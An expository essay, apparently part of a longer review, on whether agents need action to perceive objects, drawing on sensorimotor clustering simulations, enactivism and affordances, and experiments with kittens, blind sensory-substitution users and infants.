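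Here each sᵢ is a sensory state, one complete reading of the sensors, and Δmᵢⱼ is the movement that leads from state sᵢ to state sⱼ. P is the probability that the agent senses sⱼ if it starts from sᵢ and makes that movement. The threshold α is a high probability, which the designer sets lower if the sensors or the world are noisy. An object is therefore a set of sensory states in which a movement can reliably take the agent from any state to any other, and it ends where the predictions stop being reliable.

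The algorithm for finding such sets has three stages:

1. The agent explores a scene completely and stores every transition as a starting state, a movement and a resulting state.
2. Something in the scene changes, and the agent explores again. Whenever it meets a state it remembers, it repeats the stored movements and checks whether the results are the same. This happens many times, and the probability of a transition is the number of scenes in which it held divided by the number of scenes explored.
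3. A standard clustering method looks for groups of states that have high probabilities among themselves and low probabilities of leading elsewhere.

The method depends on the world changing, but not too quickly. When the agent has seen only one scene, every stored transition has worked every time, so the whole scene counts as a single object. If everything changed before the agent could look around, no transition would be reliable, so nothing would count as an object.

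### A world of ten cells

For example, suppose the world is a row of ten cells and the sensor reads one cell at a time. The background cells have the values 11 to 20 from left to right. An object three cells long, with the values 3, 9 and 4, covers a different part of the background in each of four scenes.

| Scene | Cell 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
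| 1 | **3** | **9** | **4** | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| 2 | 11 | 12 | 13 | **3** | **9** | **4** | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| 3 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | **3** | **9** | **4** | 19 | 20 |
| 4 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | **3** | **9** | **4** |

In every scene, moving one cell right from 3 leads to 9, and moving one more leads to 4. These transitions inside the object hold in all 4 scenes, so each has a probability of 1. Moving one cell right from 14 leads to 15 in scenes 1, 3 and 4, but in scene 2 the object covers both cells, so the probability is 0.75. Moving one cell right from the object's last cell, which reads 4, leads to 14 only in scene 1, so the probability is 0.25. With α at 0.9, only the readings 3, 9 and 4 form an object.

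With α at 0.75, however, the pairs 14 and 15 and 19 and 20 would also count as objects, though they are only parts of the background that the moving object seldom covered. In a much larger world, the object would cover any given part of the background even less often, and the background's probabilities would be closer to 1. Distinguishing objects from background here therefore depends on the threshold as well as on the idea of reliable transitions.

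The result also depends on how transitions are counted. The algorithm divides by all the scenes, but the definition uses the probability of reaching 15 *given* that the agent starts from 14. The agent cannot start from 14 in scene 2, because the object covers it. The definition therefore excludes that scene, and the transition holds in 3 of 3 scenes, so no threshold could separate this pair from the object. A change in the background would separate them if 15 were no longer beside 14.

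### The simulations

Laflaquière and Hemion first tested the algorithm in a one-dimensional world of 150 cells, each with a value from 1 to 10. The object was 40 cells long, with random values that stayed fixed, and the sensor read three neighbouring cells at once. To save computation, they had the agent process only readings in which the middle cell stood out from its neighbours. The first scene had 27 such readings.

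After 350 changes of scene, the readings fell into two clusters. One corresponded to the object and contained seven sensory states, with every transition among them having the highest possible probability. The other corresponded to the background, which had stayed the same throughout. Its transition probabilities were lower only because the object sometimes covered parts of it. When Laflaquière and Hemion reran the simulation with a 5% chance that the background would change in each new scene, the object's cluster stayed the same, but the background's transition probabilities became low.

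They then used a grid of 50 by 50 cells with three objects, each 20 by 20 cells, and a sensor that read a three-by-three patch. The scene again changed 350 times, with a 5% chance each time that the background would change. The algorithm found three clear clusters, one for each object. Their probabilities were not always the maximum, because the objects sometimes overlapped.

This is an achievement for a learner that starts with no knowledge of space, objects or even its own sensor. The objects had the same kind of random values as the background, so the agent could not have found them from any single view. But the tests were easy in other ways. The agent memorized only the transitions in the first scene, and in the grid world the researchers made sure that no object covered another in that scene. They also gave the clustering method the number of clusters in advance.

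It is also unclear in what sense these are objects *for the agent*. Laflaquière and Hemion say that the agent needs only the transition probabilities, and that the clustering is mainly there to make the result visible to people. The agent doesn't use the clusters. It can predict what it would sense on another part of an object, but it is the researchers who see that those predictions belong together.

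### What counts as one thing

Le Hir, Sigaud and Laflaquière (2018) extended the method in *Identification of Invariant Sensorimotor Structures as a Prerequisite for the Discovery of Objects*. Their agent moved a 3 × 3 pixel sensor around a 20 × 20 grid containing two irregular shapes. At each step, a shape could move or disappear and the background could change. The program determined the number of clusters itself and correctly found three: a tightly connected one for each shape and a loosely connected one for the background. Given one small patch of a shape, it could predict the rest.

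Le Hir and colleagues call the shapes "proto-objects", because a structure that stays the same may not be all there is to an object. Their further tests support this caution:

- When the background never changed, it became a third proto-object. The more often it changed, the easier it was to find the others.
- When two separate shapes always moved together, the program treated them as one, because it had no notion that the parts of an object should be next to each other.
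- When the two shapes were identical, the program again found only one.
- When there were five or more shapes, they covered each other so often that the program no longer found clear clusters.

The first two results are not obviously mistakes. Young infants also see two touching things as one until they move separately, and someone who had never seen a cup leave a table might reasonably take the two for a single thing. The result with identical shapes is more serious. Two matching cups are still two objects, and an agent should be able to tell which one it drank from. The program recognizes a *kind* of thing wherever it appears but cannot track a particular one. Le Hir and colleagues say that doing so would require memory and a sense of position.

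The cup behind the book causes a similar problem. When a shape vanishes from the grid, the program's probabilities are the same whether something has covered the shape or it has gone. The program can predict the hidden middle of a shape from a visible part, but it does not treat a completely hidden shape as still there. Of the three parts of objecthood, the definition explains boundedness best. It partly explains lasting, and it explains being the same thing again only when no two things are alike.

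### Recent formal work

Later formal work has been more about action and sensation in general than about objects. Pak reduces the four kinds of contingency to two basic ones, "constraints", which follow from physical laws, and "habits", which unfold over time as an agent acts. In the simplest mathematical version, the agent's sensory state is a list of numbers, and each action is a matrix that turns the list into a new one. Pak points out that this version assumes only the agent's actions change its sensory state. This is a serious limitation for a theory of objects, because nothing in such a world moves by itself, and Laflaquière and Hemion's agent would find only one object, the whole scene.

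A viewer's movement can sometimes replace the object movement used in these simulations. Pak describes an algorithm by Doris Tsao and her collaborators that separates objects using the breaks in visual motion that appear at the edges of surfaces as a viewer moves. The algorithm can therefore find the edges of a stationary object, although a film from a moving camera would contain the same breaks.

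*A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (2025) addresses an earlier stage of learning. It models experiments in which babies discover that their movements have effects, for example when a ribbon ties an arm to a mobile above the crib. Researchers in this area presume that babies use such discoveries first to distinguish their bodies from their surroundings, and later to handle objects. Rafiee and Sutton list several AI frameworks in which an agent predicts how its actions will change what it senses, including world models, which are learned models of how a scene will change. These frameworks can predict very well, but they do not by themselves specify which predictions belong to the same object.

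### Whether a recording would be enough

Laflaquière and Hemion's agent found objects by moving its sensor, but it never pushed, lifted or turned anything. The simulation moved the objects. This raises the question of whether a program that never moved could have found the same objects from a record of the same transitions.

Before the clustering step, Laflaquière and Hemion drop the motor values as "irrelevant for this analysis" and keep only the probabilities. Movement still matters to the method, because the agent needed the motor values earlier to count how often a particular movement led from one state to another.

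When Le Hir and colleagues removed the motor commands from the record, so that the program knew only how often one sensory state followed another, it no longer found any objects. The ten-cell world shows why. If the sensor jumps to a random cell each time, a reading of 3 is followed by 9 one time in ten, and by 14 almost as often. Without the size of each jump, the program can't tell that 9 is always next to 3 and 14 is not.

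The program therefore needs information about movements but doesn't need to make them. Le Hir and colleagues had the agent take 30 million steps and analysed the stored record afterwards, so any other computer with the same file would have found the same clusters. The agent chose its movements at random, so it made no difference that they were its own. The program doesn't need to identify the movements, only to detect when two of them were the same. For objects in this sense, the acquisition claim is false, because a program could find them by passive learning from another agent's recorded actions.

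Even the record of movements is necessary only because the sensor is so small. A camera that covered all ten cells at once would show 3, 9 and 4 side by side in every scene, and a program could find the object from those views alone. The motor values give the distance between two of the narrow sensor's readings, which a wider view already shows.

Le Hir and colleagues concede that their work could be seen as pattern identification, but they give three reasons for describing it in terms of an agent. They count anything that produces actions as an agent, they plan to study agents that choose actions for a goal, and in one simulation the agent could also rotate the shapes. Each rotation turned both shapes by 90 degrees and left the background unchanged, and the program still found two clusters, though slightly looser ones. Rotating the shapes comes closer to handling an object, but the program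 could have learned just as much from a record of someone else's rotations.

Acting could still save time, which would support the practical claim. An agent in the ten-cell world that could push the 3 and see the 9 and the 4 move with it would learn from one push what otherwise takes several scenes. A recording also includes only the movements that somebody made. This matters little when an agent has tried every position in a small grid, but it could matter a great deal outside one.

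The agent that sorts bumps supports enactivism better, because its behaviour depends on a closed loop. If it received a recording of earlier readings, its movements would no longer affect its input, so a small error in position would go uncorrected and it would swing in the wrong place. This agent's way of telling narrow bumps from wide ones therefore consists partly in acting. But its task was to approach one kind of bump and avoid the other, which nothing could do without moving. An observer with a record of the agent's positions and readings could work out each bump's width while sitting still.

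## Affordances, needs and whether objects exist apart from the agent

The simulated agent approached narrow bumps and avoided wide ones because researchers had selected for that behavior, and nothing was at stake for the agent. Animals approach and avoid things for reasons of their own. Enactivists build on this difference by asking both what a thing lets an animal do and why the animal would want to do it. Both approaches tie objects closely to the agent, which makes it hard to explain how a cup can be the same thing when the agent isn't thirsty, or for another agent.

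### What a thing offers

James Gibson coined the noun "affordance" for what the surroundings offer an animal, good or bad. He proposed that the layout of surfaces may itself constitute what they afford. An animal that perceives the surfaces would then perceive the affordances too, without first working out what an object is and then what it is for. An animal also learns about itself when it perceives an affordance, since someone who sees a handle as graspable sees it as the right size for their own hand.

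In Rutar and colleagues' example, a thirsty person can drink from a cup and a spider can hide in the same cup. The cup's width and depth are the same in both cases, and only the agents' bodies and abilities differ. But the example works only because whoever describes it already counts one cup, and neither use explains why there is only one.

### Handles, hands and reaction times

In *On the relations between seen objects and components of potential actions*, Tucker and Ellis (1998) tested whether seeing an object involves its affordances. They showed people photographs of graspable objects, such as frying pans, and asked them to press a key with the left or right hand as fast as possible to indicate whether each object was upright or inverted. The direction of the handle was irrelevant to the task, yet people answered faster when it pointed towards the hand they had to use. In another experiment,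 people responded by turning the wrist, and grasping the objects shown would require a clockwise or anticlockwise turn. Tucker and Ellis concluded that seeing an object automatically readies parts of the actions it affords, even in someone who doesn't intend to act.

The handle effect is small. *A meta-analysis of the object-based compatibility effect* (2019) combined 88 results from 2,359 participants and estimated an average effect size of 0.106, or about 10 milliseconds. Warman, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Is there a lower visual field advantage for object affordances?*, did not find the effect when 68 people kept their eyes on the middle of the picture. They responded in 623 milliseconds on average whether or not the handle matched the hand. Another 68 people looked at a point above or below the picture. They responded about 13 milliseconds faster to a matching handle when the picture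 fell in the lower half of their vision, where people usually handle objects, but no faster when it fell in the upper half.

Part of the effect may come from attention rather than grasping. People respond faster on the side where something appears, even when its position is irrelevant, which psychologists call the Simon effect. A handle that sticks out to the right could speed up right-hand responses by drawing attention to that side. In one experiment that Warman and colleagues describe, people saw silhouettes of teapots and were faster on the side of the spout, which stuck out further than the handle. Tucker and Ellis had found no handle effect when people answered with two fingers of one hand, as one would expect if the effect came from readying a hand to grasp. But *Within- and between-hand correspondence effects for objects* discusses work by Cho and Proctor, who found effects of similar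 size with one hand and with two.

Other results favor affordances. Warman and colleagues cite an experiment in which an object appeared either in front of a clear screen or behind it, and the handle mattered only when the object was in front, where the viewer could have grasped it. The location effect may also depend on whether action is possible. In *Simon says "stay in touch"*, Paavola, Mordkoff and Moore (2026) had 96 people in virtual reality report the color of a pole by pulling a trigger with the left or right hand. The poles had no handles, but their position affected responses more when they were within reach. This difference remained after the researchers matched the near and far poles for apparent size and angle. However, the near poles were also closer to people's hands, which may have drawn more attention to the poles.

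Intentions seem to matter more than Tucker and Ellis thought. Bub and Masson (2010), in *Grasping Beer Mugs*, point out that the original instructions told people to judge whether an object was upright by thinking about its use. In their own experiments, people responded to a color while looking at an irrelevant picture of an object such as a beer mug. The direction of the handle made a difference when people responded by reaching out to grasp a device, but not when they pressed a key. Yu, Abrams and Zacks (2014), in *Limits on Action Priming by Pictures of Objects*, tried to reproduce and extend the original finding in seven experiments. According to Paavola and colleagues, the effect appeared only when people explicitly imagined using the objects.

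These experiments measure how seeing an object affects action, but Rutar and colleagues also cite a study of the opposite direction. Flusberg, Dils and Boroditsky (2010), in *Motor Affordances in Object Perception*, showed people a photograph of a hand for three seconds, then a drawing that could be a football or a coffee bean. The hand was in either a power grasp, suited to large objects, or a precision grasp, suited to small ones. Among the 115 people who saw the hand first, those who saw a power grasp were more likely to name something large, though the association was modest (equivalent to a correlation of about 0.25). Other people saw the drawing before the hand, and for them the type of grasp made no reliable difference, so participants were probably not just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. But the photograph could have brought large or small things to mind without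 involving the viewer's own capacity to grasp, and Flusberg and colleagues could not rule this out.

In a follow-up study, *Viewing and performing actions can change what you see*, Dils, Flusberg and Boroditsky (2012) used new ambiguous pictures. After seeing a hand, 61% of 617 people shown a picture that could be a flashlight or a bolt named the object that suited the hand's grasp, as did 58% of 331 people shown one that could be an apple or a cherry. The researchers then had 79 people move tennis balls or small bouncy balls, with their hands out of sight, while naming pictures that included the apple or cherry. Only 33% named the fruit that suited their own grip. Dils and colleagues suggest that seeing and acting share representations, so using them for one interferes with the other. They also acknowledge that making the same movement 34 times may have temporarily biased people against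 it.

The follow-up is fair evidence that action can influence how people identify an object. Rutar and colleagues go further, writing that later findings suggest representations of affordances are "constitutive" of object perception. They cite evidence that people named the second of two pictured objects more accurately when both called for similar actions, as pliers and a nutcracker do. Flusberg and colleagues point out that things people use in similar ways tend to be alike in other ways too. Even without this confound, the finding would show only that readiness to act helps people recognize objects, which doesn't make it part of recognition.

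If readiness to act were part of seeing an object, blocking that readiness should seriously impair seeing it. Dils and colleagues describe an experiment in which people squeezed a rubber ball in one hand while responding to pictures of tools. They were slower and less accurate when a tool's handle pointed towards the busy hand, but this is a much smaller effect than failing to see the tool. All these experiments also concern what *kind* of thing people see. Someone deciding between a football and a coffee bean already sees one bounded shape, so we learn little from the results about how people come to see it as one thing.

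### What needs add

A full cup offers a drink to anyone with hands and a mouth, but only a thirsty person has a reason to take it. The strand of enactivism that Varela and Thompson founded, and that the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo later developed, tries to explain where such reasons come from. Lenay (2021), in *Perceiving at a distance*, traces the idea back to a living cell, which keeps rebuilding the chemical network that keeps it alive. Andreas Weber and Varela argued in 2002 that such a being has a basic purpose, which is to go on existing, and that this gives its surroundings "a ubiquitous scale of value". Enactivists use the term "sense-making" for an organism's activity of treating what it meets as good or bad for it. Applied to objects, the argument runs as follows:

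1. A living thing constantly produces and repairs its own parts, and it dies if it stops.
2. Some of what it meets helps it to continue, and some harms it.
3. It can register whether its condition is getting better or worse, and adjust what it does.
4. Things can therefore go well or badly by the organism's own standard, and not only by an observer's.
5. The organism deals with its surroundings by that standard, so its world is divided into what helps, what threatens and what doesn't matter.
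6. Objects are some of the things it distinguishes in this way, so what counts as an object for it depends on its needs.

In 2005 Di Paolo added adaptivity, the ability to register better and worse. In the original theory a cell either maintained itself or did not, so nothing distinguished a healthy cell from a starving one. *Bringing Forth Within* (2020) explains how enactivists have since extended the argument beyond survival. They now hold that habits and whole ways of life also sustain themselves, so a cup could matter to someone because it is part of a morning routine. They also argue that AI systems don't understand anything, because they have no life of their own to maintain.

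Lenay doubts that the argument establishes a standard that belongs to the organism. He thinks it moves without explanation from "being a stake" to "having a stake". A cell's survival depends on what happens to it, but at any moment the cell is in one state and on one path. An observer who can see the other possible paths can call one of them better. For the *cell* to have something at stake, unrealized possibilities would have to be present to it in some way, since a danger is something that has not happened yet. Lenay concludes that sense-making presupposes a relation to what is absent or has not yet happened, and so cannot explain how an organism comes to have that relation.

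Even if an organism has its own standard for what matters, it is a large step from there to a world of objects. A bacterium that swims towards more sugar has food in its world, but it need not have any *piece* of food. It distinguishes better directions from worse ones, and a direction has no edges and cannot be lost and found again. Needs may explain why an agent picks out a cup and ignores a crack in the table, but they do not explain what makes the cup one lasting thing.

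### The same cup for every purpose

Someone can drink from a cup, later keep pencils in it, and then use it to carry a spider outside. What the cup offers changes with the person's needs, but the cup stays the same, and someone else can then wash it. If a thing is an object for an agent only because it matters to that agent, it is unclear why the cup is one object rather than three, or why it remains an object when nobody wants anything from it. The difficulty is especially plain in the claim by the enactivist John Stewart, whom Lenay quotes, that "there is no other 'object' of knowledge than the subject's own dynamic existence".

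P. F. Strawson explained objectivity without reference to needs. In *Individuals* (1959), he argued that to think of things as existing apart from oneself, one must be able to make sense of finding the same thing again after losing track of it. This requires a single framework of places where a thing can be while nobody perceives it. To test the idea, he imagined a being that could only hear. If a sound stopped and started again, the being would have no reason to think that one sound had continued unheard. Strawson therefore added a constant background sound whose pitch served as a position, so that an unheard sound could still be somewhere. On this account, a cup seen in the evening is the same cup seen that morning because it followed one path through space, regardless of what anyone used it for.

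Tyler Burge, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), thinks that accounts like Strawson's require too much, because many animals perceive objects without any idea of a world that exists apart from them. He finds the beginnings of objectivity in perceptual constancies. As a viewer backs away from a cup, its image on the retina shrinks, but the visual system continues to represent a cup of the same size. It thereby separates the cup's properties from the effects of the viewer's position. Burge also insists that accuracy is different from usefulness. A hare that bolts from a harmless shadow has misperceived it, though its habit of bolting may keep it alive. The hare's mistake is hard to explain if an organism's needs are the only standard for its perception.

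Burge's constancies resemble the laws of changing appearance that O'Regan and Noë describe, since both concern what stays the same as the view changes. An enactivist could therefore use the sensorimotor strand to explain why the cup is one thing and the autonomy strand to explain why anyone cares about it. This division is natural, but an enactivist who accepts it gives up the claim that needs determine what the objects are.

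Another enactive reply appeals to shared practices. *Bringing Forth Within* describes a view on which affordances depend on the abilities available in a whole way of life, rather than on what one individual can do or wants at the moment. This explains how a cup can be for drinking, for everyone who shares the practice, even when nobody in the room is thirsty. But it is less clear how the view explains why someone who digs up a strange metal object in the garden sees one solid thing before anyone knows what it is for.

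### Meeting another perceiver

Lenay proposes that perceivers experience things as outside themselves partly because of other perceivers. His proposal grew out of perceptual-crossing experiments that Malika Auvray, Lenay and Stewart reported in 2009. Two blindfolded people each moved a cursor along a line and felt a touch on a finger whenever it met something. It could meet the other person's cursor, a motionless object, or a lure that copied the other person's movements at a fixed distance from their cursor. All three felt the same, and each person's task was to click when they met the other person.

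About 66% of clicks followed contact with the other person's cursor, 23% followed contact with the lure and 11% followed contact with the motionless object. People clicked on the cursor more often than the lure because they met it more often, since after any single contact they were about as likely to click for either. When two cursors crossed, both people felt it and turned back, so they kept meeting, whereas a person whose lure was touched felt nothing and moved on. Much of the pair's success in telling a person from a copy therefore came from their interaction.

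Lenay extends this to objects at a distance. He concludes that one perceiver's sensorimotor regularities raise the question of how we experience a thing as over there, but are not enough to explain it. He suggests that when the reciprocity between two perceivers begins to disappear, a perceiver can experience something as separate, in a space of possibilities, without leaving the domain of interaction.

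The 2009 results give this proposal limited support. Interaction can help people find each other, but people in the study told the motionless object from the moving ones largely by their own exploration. Many animals that hunt alone also judge distances well. Lenay can reply that he wants to explain the *experience* of things as external, not just the ability to judge their distance. This answers the objection from solitary hunters but makes the proposal harder to test, because an animal's success at reaching its prey would no longer count as evidence for or against it.

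### What it means to bring forth an object

The claim that agents "bring forth" their objects has a realist and a constructivist reading. On the realist reading, the surroundings already have a structure, and an agent's body, skills and needs determine which parts of it become objects for that agent. On the constructivist reading, there are no objects until an agent's activity makes them. *Bringing Forth Within* compares three accounts of affordances that differ on the same question.

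| An affordance is | Does it exist before anyone can use it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting disposition of the surroundings | Yes | A newspaper offers reading only to people who know its language |
| A relation between the surroundings and one animal's abilities | No | An animal could not learn from an affordance that did not yet exist for it |
| A relation between the surroundings and the abilities in a way of life | Yes, for a newcomer to that way of life | It is unclear how anyone could invent a radically new practice |

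Edward Baggs and Anthony Chemero try to reconcile the first two accounts by distinguishing two senses of "environment". The habitat is the set of resources available to a typical member of a species, and it exists before any particular individual is born. The umwelt is the world as one individual experiences it, which changes as that individual gains and loses skills. A newspaper in an unfamiliar language is part of a person's habitat, but it becomes readable in their umwelt only once they learn the language.

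Chemero has called the theory of autopoiesis "troublingly idealistic". Enactivists usually answer that they hold a middle position, in which some structures exist independently of minds but come to depend on minds once we know them. This could mean only that a cup can't be known without a knower, which no realist would deny. If it means that the cup itself comes to depend on being known, the position is the same as the constructivist reading.

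The example of the person and the spider is hard to reconcile with that reading. If the person pours tea into the cup where the spider is hiding, the spider drowns, although tea and cups play no part in its world. The simplest explanation is that both are dealing with the same hollow piece of china. A constructivist can say that this one cup belongs to the narrator's world, but then has to explain why tea poured into a cup in the narrator's world drowns the spider.

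Weber and Varela's own distinction also fits the realist reading better. They distinguish between the physical impacts an organism receives and the world as the organism evaluates it, and the impacts do not depend on the evaluation. An agent's needs can then determine whether the cup becomes an object for that agent without determining where the cup's edges are, and an agent with quite different needs could find the same edges.

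## Whether infants, animals and people need action to perceive objects

If an agent's needs don't determine where a cup's edges are, the agent has to learn where they are, and also that the cup still exists when nobody can see it. The acquisition claim is that it can learn these things only through its own action. If so, perceivers who have had little chance to act should have trouble with both. Researchers have tested this prediction in kittens, babies, newly hatched chicks and adults born without hands.

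These perceivers lacked different kinds of action. An animal can move its eyes, handle a thing by grasping, pushing or turning it, or move its head or body to get another view. Rutar and colleagues give the example of a cat that sways its head before pouncing, which makes near things shift more than far ones. Researchers can find or raise perceivers that have never handled anything, but they can hardly stop a seeing animal from looking around. The evidence about handling is therefore much better than the evidence about looking.

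### Kittens on a carousel

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known evidence for the acquisition claim. They raised ten pairs of kittens mostly in the dark and put each pair in a lit, striped cylinder for three hours a day. One kitten in each pair walked around in a harness. Bars and chains linked the harness to a gondola that carried the other kitten and copied the first one's every turn. Both kittens got much the same changing view, but only the walking kitten produced it by its own movement.

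Held and Hein then placed each kitten on a narrow bridge with a shallow drop on one side and an apparently deep one on the other, a setup psychologists call a visual cliff. The kittens that had walked stepped down on the shallow side, while those that had ridden showed no clear preference. Varela, Thompson and Rosch took the experiment to support the view that animals see objects by using sight to guide action, not by extracting visual features. Pak cites it as evidence that passive movement is not enough for perceptual learning.

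Held and Hein's kitten experiment is limited evidence that animals need action to perceive objects. It measured how kittens stepped and reached, not whether they could tell one object from another or expected a hidden object to still exist. The kittens that were carried instead of walking could follow a moving object with their eyes, and they behaved normally after two days of running free in a lit room.

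Hein and others later had each kitten walk with only one eye open and ride with only the other open. The kitten avoided the deep side when it used its "walking" eye but not when it used its "riding" eye, so the original riders had not simply become afraid to move. Other kittens, raised unable to see their own paws, stretched them out towards a surface but could not guide them to a particular spot. The kittens in these experiments seem to have been learning to connect sight with particular body movements. A kitten without that connection might see the edge of a table perfectly well but not know how to move its paw in response.

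Other researchers had difficulty replicating the 1963 result, and Richard Walk and colleagues wondered whether the riders had just been bored. In 1988 they tested kittens that could not walk around. Some watched toy cars, and others drove a small cart by lifting their heads against a switch. Both groups later told the deep side from the shallow side, but kittens that had spent a similar time in the light with less to hold their attention did not. The kittens that watched the cars are a counterexample to the claim that an animal must walk to learn to see depth.

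The kittens in the gondola still moved their eyes, however, and eye movement may be the more basic requirement. Hein's *Report of Progress and Proposed Studies* describes experiments that immobilized kittens' eyes to test whether eye movements provide an innate link between vision and movement. If they do, the kittens in the gondola were never fully passive.

Species also differ in how much experience they need to perceive depth. Simply Psychology's *Visual Cliff Experiment (Gibson & Walk, 1960)* describes kittens that spent their first 27 days in the dark. They had no preference for the shallow side at first, but they matched other kittens after about a week in the light. Chicks, lambs and kids never crossed to the deep side. According to Nautilus, the chicks were less than a day old, so some animals can perceive depth without first learning to by walking.

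Held found a similar pattern in adults who wore prisms that shifted their view to one side. People who walked around learned to correct for the shift, while people pushed in a wheelchair did not. But several other laboratories found no such difference, and in some experiments people adapted without moving. By the late 1970s most researchers thought that moving oneself helps people adapt but isn't necessary.

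### Objects felt through a camera

In the late 1960s the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues built a chair with 400 vibrating points in its back, which turned the image from a television camera into a pattern of vibration on the sitter's skin. This is the best-known example of sensory substitution, in which information normally received through one sense is delivered through another. After many hours of practice, a small group of blind volunteers learned to recognize objects such as a cup and a telephone.

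The volunteers aimed the camera themselves, which seems to have mattered a great deal. They felt patterns on their backs when they had no control over it, but began to perceive things in front of them once they could sweep it across a scene. One volunteer threw up his arms and leaned back when an experimenter suddenly zoomed in, although the vibrations were behind him.

This is good evidence that a perceiver's own movement can help turn a sensation into the perception of a thing, but weak evidence about how people first come to perceive objects. The volunteers had handled cups and chairs all their lives and were learning to find familiar things through an unfamiliar channel. It's also unclear whether they needed to move the camera or only to know how it was moving, because someone who sits still while a stranger points the camera can do neither. For the program that Le Hir and colleagues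 wrote, a record of the movements was enough.

Movement matters more when a sense provides less information at once. Lenay and colleagues attached a single light sensor to a blindfolded person's finger and connected it to one vibrator that was either on or off. People could work out the direction and distance of a lamp by moving an arm and hand, but could learn only whether the sensor was pointing at it if they held still. An eye depends on movement much less because its retina has millions of receptors.

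### Sitting up and turning toys over

Noë's question about the far side of a tomato has a counterpart in research on babies. In *Development of Three-Dimensional Object Completion in Infancy*, Soska and Johnson (2008) showed 24 babies a computer-generated wedge that pivoted only 15 degrees, so they never saw its back. The babies then watched a solid wedge and a hollow shell turn all the way around. Six-month-olds looked longer at the shell, as if they had taken the original wedge to be solid. Four-month-olds had no preference.

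Most babies learn to sit without support between these ages, which frees their hands. Soska, Adolph and Johnson (2010), in *Systems in Development*, therefore repeated the test with 28 babies between four and a half and seven and a half months old. They asked parents how long each baby had been sitting alone and filmed the babies playing with four toys. Babies looked longer at the hollow shell if they had been sitting alone for longer, or if they were better at turning toys, fingering them and passing them between their hands *while looking at them*.

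The explanation is plausible because a baby who turns a toy over sees its back. But the study was small, another 19 babies did not provide usable data, and a third factor could lead babies both to sit early and to see the wedge as solid. A baby would also see the toy's back if a parent turned it. Soska and colleagues think it helps more when the baby turns the toy, because the baby's hands and arms provide information about the movement that changed the view. Their design could not separate the effect of that information from the effect of the changing view.

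They also describe the psychologist Amy Needham's finding that babies who spent longer holding and looking at toys, and who switched more often between looking and mouthing, were more likely to see two touching objects as separate. This is again a correlation. To find out whether handling is the cause, researchers have to give some babies more of it than others.

In 2002, Needham and colleagues gave three-month-olds, who can rarely grasp anything, mittens covered in Velcro and toys that stuck to them. The babies played for ten minutes a day for two weeks. Afterwards they made about seven reaches in four minutes, compared with five for untrained babies. They also looked at the training toys for about twice as long as untrained babies did, but did not look longer at new toys. Van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020) point out in *The sticky mittens paradigm* that nobody had measured the babies' looking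 before the training, so the groups may have differed from the start.

In a later experiment, other babies watched a parent move the toys and touch them to the babies' hands, which comes closer to comparing action with passive learning. The share of time spent reaching and grasping rose from 12% to 30% for the babies with mittens and from 5% to 12% for the babies who watched. Both increased about two and a half times, so the apparent advantage of the mittens depends heavily on the groups' different starting levels.

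Two later studies did not reproduce the effect. In *Learning to reach with "sticky" or "non-sticky" mittens*, 24 babies trained for 16 days, and only those with non-sticky mittens looked at and touched toys at the same time more than untrained babies did. Needham and colleagues suspected that prickly Velcro had discouraged the babies with sticky mittens. The researchers replied in *Bare fingers but no obvious influence of prickly velcro* that touching the Velcro was not associated with poor reaching, and that Needham's experiments lacked important controls. *A Pre-registered sticky mittens study* (van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues, 2022) randomly assigned 96 Swedish babies to mittens, watching or no training. All three groups reached more after two weeks, and the mittens made no difference. Families completed only about 90 of the planned 140 minutes of training, but the result was the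 same among babies who had at least an hour.

How often a baby reaches is only indirectly relevant to objecthood. Van den Berg and Gredebäck find that the mittens most strongly affect how babies understand *other people's* reaching. The evidence about objects is limited. In one experiment, four-and-a-half-month-olds who had used sticky mittens noticed when a simple collision ran in reverse, but they did not carry this over to new situations. In another, the mittens did not improve babies' ability to recognize a rotated object. In a study without mittens, six-month-olds recognized a rotated object better after handling it than after watching it, which supports the practical claim. But Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026), in *Exploring infant action processing*, point out that babies who act also get more chances to see the action. Some of the benefit may therefore come from what they see.

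### Piaget's hidden toys

Piaget based the boldest version of the acquisition claim on close observation of his own three children. He concluded that babies begin with sensations tied to their own activity and take about a year and a half to build lasting objects out of them. His main evidence was how babies search. If someone covers a toy with a cloth, a six-month-old who was reaching for it usually gives up, as though it no longer existed. From about eight or nine months, babies lift the cloth. But if they have found the toy several times in one place and then watch someone hide it in another, they often search the first place. Piaget thought that babies at this stage did not yet understand the toy as separate from the action that had previously uncovered it.

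A baby might also fail to search because getting a toy from under a cloth means doing one thing in order to do another, which is difficult at six months. In 1986 Bruce Hood and Peter Willatts tested five-month-olds without a cloth. They showed the babies a toy, held the babies' hands while the lights went out, and then let go. The babies reached more often towards the side where they had seen the toy. This suggests that some of Piaget's babies knew more than they could show, although babies who reach in the dark have already had some practice at reaching.

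### What babies look at

To test babies with even less manual skill, psychologists measure where they look. In a violation-of-expectation test, a researcher compares how long babies look at a possible event and a matched impossible one, assuming that surprise holds their attention. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, showed babies a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees like a drawbridge. Once the babies lost interest, the researchers placed a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen hid the box and stopped when it reached the box. In the impossible event, the screen swung all the way over, through the space where the box should have been. The babies looked longer at the impossible event.

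The screen's movement in the impossible event was the familiar one, so a simple preference for new movements would have made babies look longer when the screen stopped short. Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, found the same result at four and a half months, and at three and a half months among babies who had quickly lost interest in the first phase. Babies this young don't search for hidden things, so their expectation cannot come from successful searching.

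Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, doubt that the babies in the 1985 study expected anything about the box. They first showed each of 36 babies one of three events until the baby lost interest. The screen swung all the way over with no block, stopped at a block, or seemed to pass through a block. Then every baby saw all three events and a fourth, in which the screen stopped short with no block. They concluded that looking times depended on what was new or familiar to each baby. A baby who isn't quite bored with the full swing may want to see it again, which would produce the 1985 result without the baby thinking of a hidden box.

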